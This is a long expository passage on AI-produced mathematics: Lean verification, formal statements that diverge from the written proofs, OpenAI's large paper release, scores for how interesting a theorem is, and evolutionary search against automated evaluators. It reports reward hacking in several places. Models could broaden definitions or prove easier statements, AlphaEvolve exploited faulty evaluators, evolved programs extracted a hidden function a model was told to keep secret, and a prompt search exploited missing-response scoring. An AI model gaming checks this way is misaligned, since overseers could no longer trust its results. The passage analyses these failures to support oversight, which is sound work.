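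Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups directly and proved their sizes and that they are simple. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's definitions define exactly the same groups, that would rule out overly broad definitions for those 15. The other 11, including the Monster, would still need checking.

Buzzard's argument is therefore strong against accidental errors, since a typo in a definition is much more likely to exclude the intended group than to produce a broader class that happens to contain it. The argument would be weak against a system that wrote both the definitions and the proof and was rewarded only for finishing, because the system could broaden a definition to include any group it got stuck on. Buzzard does not suggest that anything like this happened with the classification.

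### When the text and the code differ

People usually read a theorem in ordinary language, alongside a note that Lean has checked it. Of the OpenAI theorems released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

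OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were unfinished. But readers can easily assume more than OpenAI claimed. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has a formalization, and the badge alone does not show which theorem Lean checked.

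The remaining 250 or so may well be fine, but people have been slow to check. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that the tests had still not been run systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. But in an earlier post, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026) found that many of the pairs of text and code "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

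Code can also state the right theorem but prove it differently from the text. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

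They then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 in the text bounds a function and its derivatives up to order m, using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorems need order m + 5, so they are weaker. The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up the function:

- For a wave of frequency k, m derivatives multiply its size by about |k|ᵐ.
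- Solving the equation in the lemma can cost one more factor of |k|.
- Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input shrink the wave by |k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves |k|⁻³.

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the power is below −2. The written proof uses a power of −3, while the Lean proof uses one more derivative to reach −4. The written bound therefore looks correct, but Lean has not checked it.

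Another, deeper mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds a term involving pressure using only a measure of how far apart the solutions' velocities are. The Lean proof's bound also uses the gradient of that difference, and its argument is a different one that avoids a theorem cited in the text. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean bound can't be converted into the written one.

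AI translations of proofs can depart from the text because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and that test doesn't reward staying close to the text. If the text is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Translation also exposed problems in human work on finite simple groups, where Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proofs.

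Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the Navier–Stokes theorem, and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Avigad and colleagues see little remaining doubt about the result, although they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. A mathematician can therefore rely on the final theorem but shouldn't cite Lemma 8.6 as checked in Lean. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because, as Torres notes, Alpöge published no written version to compare it with.

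Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can require solving an arbitrarily hard mathematical problem. Their argument rules out a method that works on every text, but people can still compare a single lemma with its Lean version, as the team did.

### Where people look least

Three of OpenAI's October papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have caught that error in any proof it checked. But it can't catch a definition that is too broad or a written lemma that differs from the Lean version. A note that Lean has checked the result also gives readers less reason to look for these problems.

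Training could make this worse, since a model that can influence the formal statement can earn the same reward by proving an easier one. Once the bugs in the kernel were fixed, the easiest way to cheat would be through the statement.

How much work this leaves for people depends on which definitions they have already checked. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because Mathlib's contributors had spent years building and reviewing the definitions it uses. Checked definitions can be reused, so five weeks spent on the finite simple groups would help with every later theorem about them. But if AI writes new definitions and other AI systems review them, as in Tau Ceti, people again depend on a judge that can make mistakes to decide what a theorem means. In a notice on *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, Google DeepMind warns that the kernel has checked the code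 but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

A supervisor with ten hours to check the classification should therefore spend them on the definitions and let the kernel check the 43 million lines of proof. At two minutes a line, ten hours would cover about 300 of the 5,600 lines of definitions.

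## Whether a correct result is important or understood

Someone who has read the definitions and seen the kernel accept a proof knows what the theorem means and that it is true, but may not know why it holds or whether it was worth proving. Lean would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it checks a proof of 1 + 1 = 2, regardless of importance. This mattered little when finding a proof took years, because few people would spend years on a theorem nobody wanted. AI has made correct theorems easy to produce, so people now have to choose which ones to read.

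### OpenAI's 722 papers

The choice became urgent on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released its collection of AI-written papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

Reports of the release gave different totals because they counted different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. A group can hold several papers. In theoretical computer science, *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 73 papers in 40 groups. The "more than 350" findings in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) and the "nearly 400" results in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’*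 (2026) both appear to be rounded from 372. Signal Desk's total of 719 manuscripts leaves out the three retracted papers.

The model fully solved fewer than 372 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 234, and special cases for another 27%. These full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems.

The result that most surprised mathematicians is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the same zeros of the zeta function, whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Nobody had ruled out zeros from any strip of fixed width, but a 199-page paper in the release proves that none has a real part above 7/8. This bound implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10⁸. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs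 the mathematics department at Rutgers, told a reporter that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

Forty-five days later, Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which implies the 7/8 result for the zeta function. The October proof was still valid, but its conclusion had become a weak special case. New results don't change whether a kernel accepts a proof, because the check doesn't depend on what else people know.

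Many of the reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) are about the work of reading the proofs. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field, group theory, on the list. Henry Wilton counted at least 13 problems he cared about and expected to need months to check and digest the proofs. He also complained that OpenAI had not sent the papers to journals, which normally help mathematicians decide what to read, and had not shared how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The last complaint seems too strong, since OpenAI did publish the number of attempts. But Leech and colleagues confirm that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used.

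An independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study advised OpenAI on how to release the papers, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results. Someone still has to decide which results are major. Leech and colleagues measured importance with ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), and found that the release includes claimed proofs for 90 of the 500. ProofAtlas makes its ranking by repeatedly asking language models which of two problems matters more and combining the answers, and warns that the result is not an expert consensus. The ranking gives OpenAI's models as much weight as any others, so their answers affected how important OpenAI's results were rated.

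### Whether mathematicians need more than truth

According to what philosophers call the Standard View, an ordinary proof is good if, with enough work, someone could turn it into a formal one. Its defenders say this explains why mathematicians rarely disagree about which proofs are correct. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that being formalizable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", by which they mean the ability to do what mathematicians need proofs to do.

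Knowing that a result is correct isn't sufficient, as a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav illustrates. Rav imagined an oracle that correctly says whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would ruin mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and with an oracle they would stop looking. Much like an answer from the oracle, a checked proof that nobody can read settles a question but gives people no method to use on the next one.

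Weatherall and Wolfson point to failed proofs of exceptional value as evidence that a proof doesn't have to be correct to be valuable. A famous example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 attempt to prove that four colours are enough for any map. It contained a mistake that took 11 years to find, but mathematicians used its main idea to prove that five colours are enough, and later in the correct proof for four.

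Two results from OpenAI's release, both on a list of highlights by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggest that learning only that a statement is true is more valuable for some questions than for others. The first result is that programs with very little memory gain nothing essential from making random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that this was never in serious doubt, although a whole community was trying to prove it. Nearly everything people wanted from this result was therefore in the proof. The second is that a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right table of yes-or-no answers. Most experts expected the opposite. If experts had given the first statement a 95% chance of being true and the second 10%, learning that the first is true would convey log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits of information, and learning that the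 second is true would convey log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits.

Mathematicians may struggle to extract the ideas from a correct proof. The release also includes a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximate answers is as hard as solving the problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one key component did, it pieced together an answer from claims throughout the paper. The explanation is useful, but no kernel checks it, so she has to judge it herself.

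Her reaction also counts against part of Rav's case: the claim, as Weatherall and Wolfson present it, that automated provers can't have new ideas at all. Moshkovitz says that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", and she expects people to learn a lot from it. Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognized one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions deeply creative. The proofs contain ideas, but people have to work to extract them.

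Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao argue in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (March 2026) that people should develop and use AI in ways that expand human understanding. Tao also ranks results by how "digested" they are. The Unique Games proof was barely digested when OpenAI released it. By contrast, mathematicians have already checked and digested the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture that an OpenAI model found earlier in 2026.

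Defenders of the Standard View can accept most of this. They say that a formal proof justifies believing a theorem, and they can agree that people also want to understand it. Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge this reply but insist that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That seems too strong for the quantum result, where the fact alone overturned what experts believed, though it is more plausible for a theorem that everyone already believed.

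### Measuring interest

Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to automate the choice of which mathematical ideas to explore. Douglas Lenat's program AM used hand-written rules to choose concepts, and rediscovered prime numbers. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and links. Graffiti kept a new inequality only if the inequality gave a tighter bound than all the earlier ones for at least one known graph. Both programs relied on their designers' guesses about what makes mathematics interesting.

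In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) instead looked at which theorems mathematicians single out. In Mathlib, contributors mark 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files, curators put theorems on lists such as "100 theorems", and 1,684 theorems have names in the documentation, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff then measured features of every theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it, including the length of the statement and the proof, how many layers of earlier results the proof rests on, and how many areas of mathematics it draws from. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of these features, with weights fitted to match people's choices.

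To test a score, he took pairs of theorems from the same area, one singled out and one not, and calculated how often the score ranked the singled-out theorem higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Score based on | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers beneath the proof | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| A language model that reads the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
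| All features and the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

When the language model also had the proof, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better than them on curated lists. Information about how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve performance.

Gangloff also found that people largely agree. He fitted one set of weights to all three kinds of choice, and on main results it ranked 75.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.3% for weights fitted to main results alone. Guessing would get 50%, so the shared weights keep 91% (25.8/28.3) of the improvement over guessing. They keep at least 98% on the other two kinds of choice. Separate weights for each area of mathematics did no better than common ones, though individual authors have stable tastes. The shared weights favour deep, broad proofs that are long compared with the statement.

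This is impressive for a weighted sum, but not accurate enough for choosing what to read from a large release. If 10 of 1,000 theorems matter and a score ranks 78.3% of pairs correctly, a theorem that matters will rank, on average, below 21.7% of the 990 that don't, or about 215 theorems.

People had also already thought every theorem in Mathlib worth including, so Gangloff's test doesn't cover the junk that a machine can produce. Here is a statement that a short script generated and verified for Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*:

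Γ(1/2)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

The first term on the left equals 1, and so does each of the three factors in the second. The right-hand side equals 2, so the statement is 1 + 1 = 2. But its proof uses facts about the gamma function, the golden ratio and the zeta function, and Gangloff's weights give a higher score for that kind of breadth. A model rewarded for high scores could learn to write such statements, so the score is open to reward hacking in a way that the kernel's check of a proof is not.

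### Why a checker can't supply taste

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a perfect checker helps a machine find valuable mathematics. Their model has three sets:

- F is the set of valid statements, and the generator can ask a checker whether any statement belongs to it.
- H is the set of valuable statements. It lies inside F, and the generator never sees it directly.
- C is the literature, which contains a share α of H.

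An adversary reveals C one statement at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a statement it hasn't yet seen. This statement can be false (not in F), trivial (in F but not in H) or valuable (in H). The generator's coverage is the share of H that it eventually produces.

The checker lets the generator avoid false statements, but it doesn't show which true ones are valuable. The generator has to infer that from the examples in C. In Li and colleagues' worst-case constructions, the examples fit several candidates for H, so any statement outside the literature might be trivial.

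A generator that is allowed only finitely many trivial statements can therefore cover little of H outside C. Even within C, the adversary can publish about half the statements first, so coverage is at most α/2. A generator that is allowed infinitely many trivial statements can also reach the 1 − α of H that isn't in the literature, so its best coverage is α/2 + (1 − α) = 1 − α/2. If the literature contains 40% of valuable mathematics, the two limits are 20% and 80%.

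The "flood" of trivia that Li and colleagues describe can be sparse. They show that about √N trivial statements among the first N (1,000 in the first million, or 0.1%) are enough to reach the higher limit. They also describe a more structured model of mathematics in which a generator needs no trivia. Their theorem describes what happens in the limit against a worst-case adversary, so it doesn't predict how much trivia a real system will produce in a year. It also treats the set of valuable statements as fixed, whereas the 7/8 result lost much of its value in 45 days. The more useful finding for oversight is that a checker, however good, gives no information about value beyond ruling out false statements.

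### Problems that people had already chosen

AI seems to be solving problems that mathematicians care about, rather than mostly producing trivia. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved in total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI was also not just searching for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

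The count is strong evidence that AI can do important mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI can tell what is important. People had posed these problems and written about them for years, so the AI systems didn't have to judge their importance. Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries. The other 68 may be harder, but at the rate djbinder found, they would last about 13 months, after which someone would have to come up with new questions worth asking.

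The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that important AI results need not stay hard to understand. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z" can all be true together. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed δ greater than 0 such that any method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case for n variables. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a method its AI had found that is faster than the hypothesis allows, along with a Lean proof that the method works. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

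Knowing that a statement is true makes it easier to look for a simple proof, because people no longer risk spending years trying to prove something false. In this case, a machine-checked proof quickly led to proofs that were easier to follow. Rav's oracle might do less harm than he feared, provided people still want to know why its answers are right. But the refutation drew many readers at once, and people may take much longer to simplify a result from one of the less noticed of OpenAI's 372 groups.

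### Whether oversight needs understanding

A supervisor often needs to know only whether a result is true. Someone who relies on a verified program doesn't need to read its proof, just as someone who has the factors of RSA-896 doesn't need to repeat the search that found them.

Understanding the proof helps when circumstances change. Omohundro's weight on a spring stays within 20 centimetres if pushes add at most 3 joules to its initial 1 joule of energy. If the limit on pushes rises to 8 joules, someone who understands the energy argument can work out that the weight now stays within √(2 × 9/200) metres, or 30 centimetres. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the first theorem has to ask for another proof. This matters little if a model can supply one in minutes, since the kernel will check it too. The supervisor only has to notice that the theorem's assumption no longer holds, which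 requires understanding the statement but not the proof.

Aaronson gives a different reason to care about understanding. He expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 groups of results, they would find new uses for them, some practical. Otherwise people could still check each theorem, but they would depend on AI to understand the ideas, find applications and suggest what to try next.

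Human overseers might also miss results that matter. Complexity theorists immediately understood what the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis meant because they had named the hypothesis and spent years listing what depended on it. If a theorem had equally large consequences but answered a question nobody had thought to ask, the kernel would confirm only that its proof was valid, as it would for a disguised proof that 1 + 1 = 2.

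## Scoring programs as a weaker form of checking

AI can also contribute to mathematics without writing proofs. Many open problems are about how good some object can be, such as how tightly circles can be packed into a square, and anyone who finds a better object has made progress. For these problems, researchers can replace the proof checker with an evaluator, a program that gives each candidate a score. People can also write evaluators for work that nobody knows how to state as a theorem, but then a high score may be only weak evidence that the work is good.

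### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system of this kind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more powerful successor. Both run the same loop:

1. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
2. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
3. The programs with the highest scores become the starting material for the next round.

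*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares FunSearch with AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Its evaluators can run for hours, whereas FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes.

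To find, say, a graph with many edges and no triangles, one can search for a short program that generates it. The best graphs often have short descriptions as code, so this search skips most of the mediocre ones. A more direct method is to start with a random graph and add or remove one edge at a time, keeping each change that helps, but this often gets stuck at a mediocre graph that no single change improves.

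But calls to a language model are slow and expensive, while testing a graph takes almost no time, so AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that do the searching themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may try millions of candidates. It receives the score of the best object it finds. In another mode, the model writes a program that should construct a good object of any size, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes.

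### What a score proves

One problem Georgiev and colleagues tried concerns sets of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6, because 1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, 4 − 0 = 4, 6 − 1 = 5 and 6 − 0 = 6.

The evaluator checks that no difference from 1 to n is missing and then computes k²/n, where k is the size of the set. Lower scores are better, and this set scores 16/6 ≈ 2.667. Mathematicians want to find C, the limit on how low the score can go. C can be no higher than the score of any valid set, so checking the six subtractions above proves that C ≤ 2.667.

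The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers everything from 1 to 6,166, which scores 128²/6,166 ≈ 2.657. AlphaEvolve failed to beat it until the researchers supplied code for a known construction, Singer difference sets. It then found a set that scores 2.639.

Scoring sets can't show that 2.639 is the best possible value, because that is a claim about every set, including those the search never tried. A lower limit on C needs a proof, and a simple one gives a limit of 2. A set of k numbers has at most k(k − 1)/2 positive differences, so n can't be larger than that, and k²/n is at least 2k/(k − 1), which is always more than 2. Mathematicians already had a harder proof that raises this limit to 2.434. C is therefore between 2.434 and 2.639, and AlphaEvolve's set closed about 8% of the previous gap.

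When a scoring program checks an object exactly, a pass is as strong as a formal proof that the object exists, provided the program has no bugs. Sometimes the object also reaches a proved limit, which shows that no better one exists. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with zeros and as many ones as possible, without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. For a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, a computer can check all 219,450 ways to choose the three rows and three columns. The search found a valid grid with 116 ones. Earlier work had proved that 117 is impossible, so 116 is the maximum.

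Bhan and colleagues settled two more sizes in this way but got only lower bounds for the other 41 open sizes. They also ran the search on seven sizes with known answers, and it reached the maximum for four. So when such a search stops improving, it may have missed something better.

AlphaEvolve fell much further short on a problem that asks for the longest possible sequence of +1s and −1s meeting one condition. For every d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on must stay between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve found a sequence of 200 terms on its own and one of 380 after a hint, but the longest possible has 1,160. On another problem, about sums and differences of sets, it raised a lower bound from 1.1446 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then raised the bound to 1.1731 with methods closer to the older ones.

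Comparing such bounds can suggest a false pattern. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to count the ways of splitting certain ordered structures into chains. According to the paper, the counts appear to fall as the structures get larger only because the larger searches ran into computational limits.

### Evaluators that approximate

Some conditions involve infinitely many cases, so an evaluator can't test them one at a time. Suppose a function f must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function f(x) = −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all 101 points, but it is negative everywhere between them. Testing at points 0.001 apart would catch this function but not −sin²(1000πx).

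A better repair is to limit how fast f can change. If its slope is never steeper than 2, f can fall by at most 0.01 between a tested point and the middle of the gap, which is 0.005 away. If the evaluator then requires f to be at least 0.01 at every tested point, passing the test proves that f is never negative anywhere.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into a similar problem on the first question they tried, which involved integrals. Their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. They would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals a program can compute exactly.

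Careful programming can turn an estimate into a proof, though the score is usually lower. One problem asks for the largest solid "sofa" that can get through a corridor with two turns, one of them vertical. AlphaEvolve proposes a path, and the evaluator starts with a solid that fills the corridor and cuts away whatever would hit a wall along the way. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of the best result at 1.84. If they count only the small cells that certainly stay inside the corridor throughout, they can prove a volume of at least 1.81. Both figures beat the estimates for two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

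Testing a program on a sample of sizes can mislead in the same way as testing it on a sample of points. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for one square in each row and each column. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n, but scored its programs only on perfect squares. It found programs that use the fewest possible tiles for those sizes, such as 45 tiles for n = 36. One of these programs gave inconsistent results when the researchers tried it on other values of n.

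### Candidates that exploited the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the problems already had proven answers, which AlphaEvolve could at best match. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team, often working outside its own fields, got comparable results in a day or two.

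The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Because the search keeps whatever scores well, this is reward hacking even though nobody is training the model.

Their clearest example concerns triangles in large graphs. Let x be the share of pairs of vertices that are joined by an edge, and y the share of triples that form a triangle. The question is how small y can be for each x. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, and the researchers wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. Each program produced 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point (x, y), joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

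The mistake was to join the points with straight lines. The true curve passes through (1/2, 0) and (2/3, 2/9) and bulges upwards between them. Halfway along, at x = 7/12, the straight line has a height of 1/9 ≈ 0.111, but in a real graph y can't be below about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and the area dropped below the true minimum. Its graphs were all genuine, but the evaluator also counted points between them that no graph can reach.

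The repaired evaluator used only what each graph proves about other values of x. Removing edges never creates triangles, so a graph at (x, y) proves that the minimum for any smaller x is at most y. Adding edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in x. The evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. With only the two graphs above, the horizontal line gives 2/9 ≈ 0.222 at x = 7/12 and the sloped line gives 3 × 1/12 = 0.25, so the upper bound is 2/9. This bound is valid but far above the true minimum of 0.119, and adding more graphs can lower it towards that minimum but never below it. With the new score, the search converged on the right curve.

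The researchers noticed the fault because they knew the answer. On an open problem, they could have mistaken the result for a new record. A proven limit gives some protection even when nobody knows the exact answer. In the problem about differences, no set can score below 2.434, so a score of 2.3 would immediately reveal a broken evaluator. But a false score of 2.5 would look like a remarkable discovery until someone checked the set.

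Putting a language model inside the evaluation creates another weakness. In a game of guessing a hidden function, evolved programs could question a cheap model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The most successful programs asked questions that made the model reveal it anyway. The researchers then restricted the model's answers to "yes" or "no". This worked better, but the model often answered harder questions incorrectly.

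More recent work separates the search from the final check. *RadonBench* (2026), a set of search problems about arrangements of points, lets each evolved program return at most 32 arrangements with whole-number coordinates. The evaluator, which the search can't change, recomputes every score, so programs can't report inflated ones. Whole-number coordinates leave little room for rounding errors. The evaluator also takes a program's score from a single arrangement, so a program can't combine the best features of several.

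The search can be simple and cheap when the check is reliable. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that calls a language model once per round and has an independent program verify the results. The script broke ten records for packing circles for $28. Bhan and colleagues spent at most about $30 on each size of grid.

### Scores that stand in for something else

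For much practical work, the evaluator measures something that only correlates with what people want. For instance, it may time a program on ten inputs when people care about its speed on every input it will receive. Even perfectly accurate timings on those ten prove nothing about the program's speed on the others.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve for a problem of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is a small model that reads the internal activity of a larger one, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve produced about 2,500 probe designs, and the evaluator scored each by its error rate on a fixed set of examples. On separate test data, the search closed about half the gap between the starting design and a perfect probe.

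Kramár and colleagues think that a large early improvement came partly from selecting lucky runs, since a probe's error rate depends on the random numbers used in training it. Suppose that all 2,500 designs have a true error rate of 3%, but that their measured rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The lowest measured rate would typically be about 2.3%, even though that design is no better than the others. Averaging four runs of each design would halve the standard deviation, and the lowest rate would then be about 2.65%. The researchers did use several runs per design to reduce this effect.

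Another part of the project used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts for testing a model's defences. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and the search exploited this until the researchers counted it as a failure. They advise starting with small searches and tracking measures that the search isn't trying to improve. If the score rises and the other measures don't, the evaluator probably needs fixing. This advice is useful, but it depends on having a second measure closer to what people want than the score is.

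### Turning a construction into a formal proof

If the evaluator checks an exact certificate, most of the proof is already there. Here is the earlier set in Lean:

```
def B : List Nat := [0, 1, 4, 6]
def D : List Nat := [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]

theorem B_covers_D :
    ∀ d ∈ D, ∃ a ∈ B, ∃ b ∈ B, a = b + d := by decide
```

The theorem is that every number in D is the difference of two numbers in B, and `decide` proves it by calculation. For the set of 128 numbers, the file could list a suitable pair for each of the 6,166 differences, so Lean wouldn't have to search for them. Proving anything about C would also require a definition of C and a proof that every valid set gives a bound on it.

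An approximate object needs an extra step to prove that an exact one exists. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593. Its evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, but computers round decimals, so the total is rarely exactly zero. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, Georgiev and colleagues could use a mathematical result to prove that a small adjustment would remove the overlaps.

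The hardest case is a program that seems to work for every size, because the evaluator has tested only some sizes. Georgiev and colleagues had such a program for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked in a three-dimensional grid of p³ points, where p is a prime and the coordinates wrap around. AlphaEvolve found a construction for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the construction's size, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, and a proof. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points. The researchers could compare such predictions with the sets the program produced, which gave them some confidence in the proof. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean, which verified the result for infinitely many primes.

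This worked because the proof was long but fairly elementary, and Mathlib already had everything it used. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate formula for the size, so the researchers couldn't compare it with exact counts and had to check the proof by hand. DeepMind's later AlphaProof Nexus doesn't need this kind of translation because it writes its proofs in Lean from the start.

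Sometimes people find the theorem by reading the program. Quanta Magazine describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for complicated structures among the ways of shuffling n cards. It produced about 50 lines of Python, which shrank to about five when n was a power of 2. The mathematicians studied the short version and discovered enormous high-dimensional cubes, which they hadn't been looking for and the evaluator hadn't measured.

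## How checkable other kinds of work are

An exact construction can become a theorem, and then a kernel can check it. Most of the work people want from AI never gets that far, so something weaker has to stand in for the kernel:

| Kind of work | Example | What checks it | What can slip through | Wait for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | The kernel | An unfaithful formal statement | Seconds to hours |
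| Verified software | Write a compiler and prove it correct | A proof checker | Behaviour that the specification gets wrong or leaves out | Minutes to hours, once the proof exists |
| Tested software | Write a web browser | Tests | A bug that no test triggers | Seconds to days |
| Empirical prediction | Predict that a diet prevents heart attacks | A clinical trial | A lucky result, or a harm nobody measured | Years |
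| Expert-graded work | Write a research paper | Specialists who read it | A mistake the readers miss | Days to months |
| Open-ended judgment | Decide which research is worth doing | Other people's opinions | A mistake that most experts share | Years, if ever |

Verdicts on the kinds of work lower in the table depend more on opinion, but they don't always take longer to reach. A diet trial takes far longer than a referee's report, but whether its participants have heart attacks doesn't depend on what the researchers hope to find.

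### Ease of training and trust

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five conditions that make it easy to train a model on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
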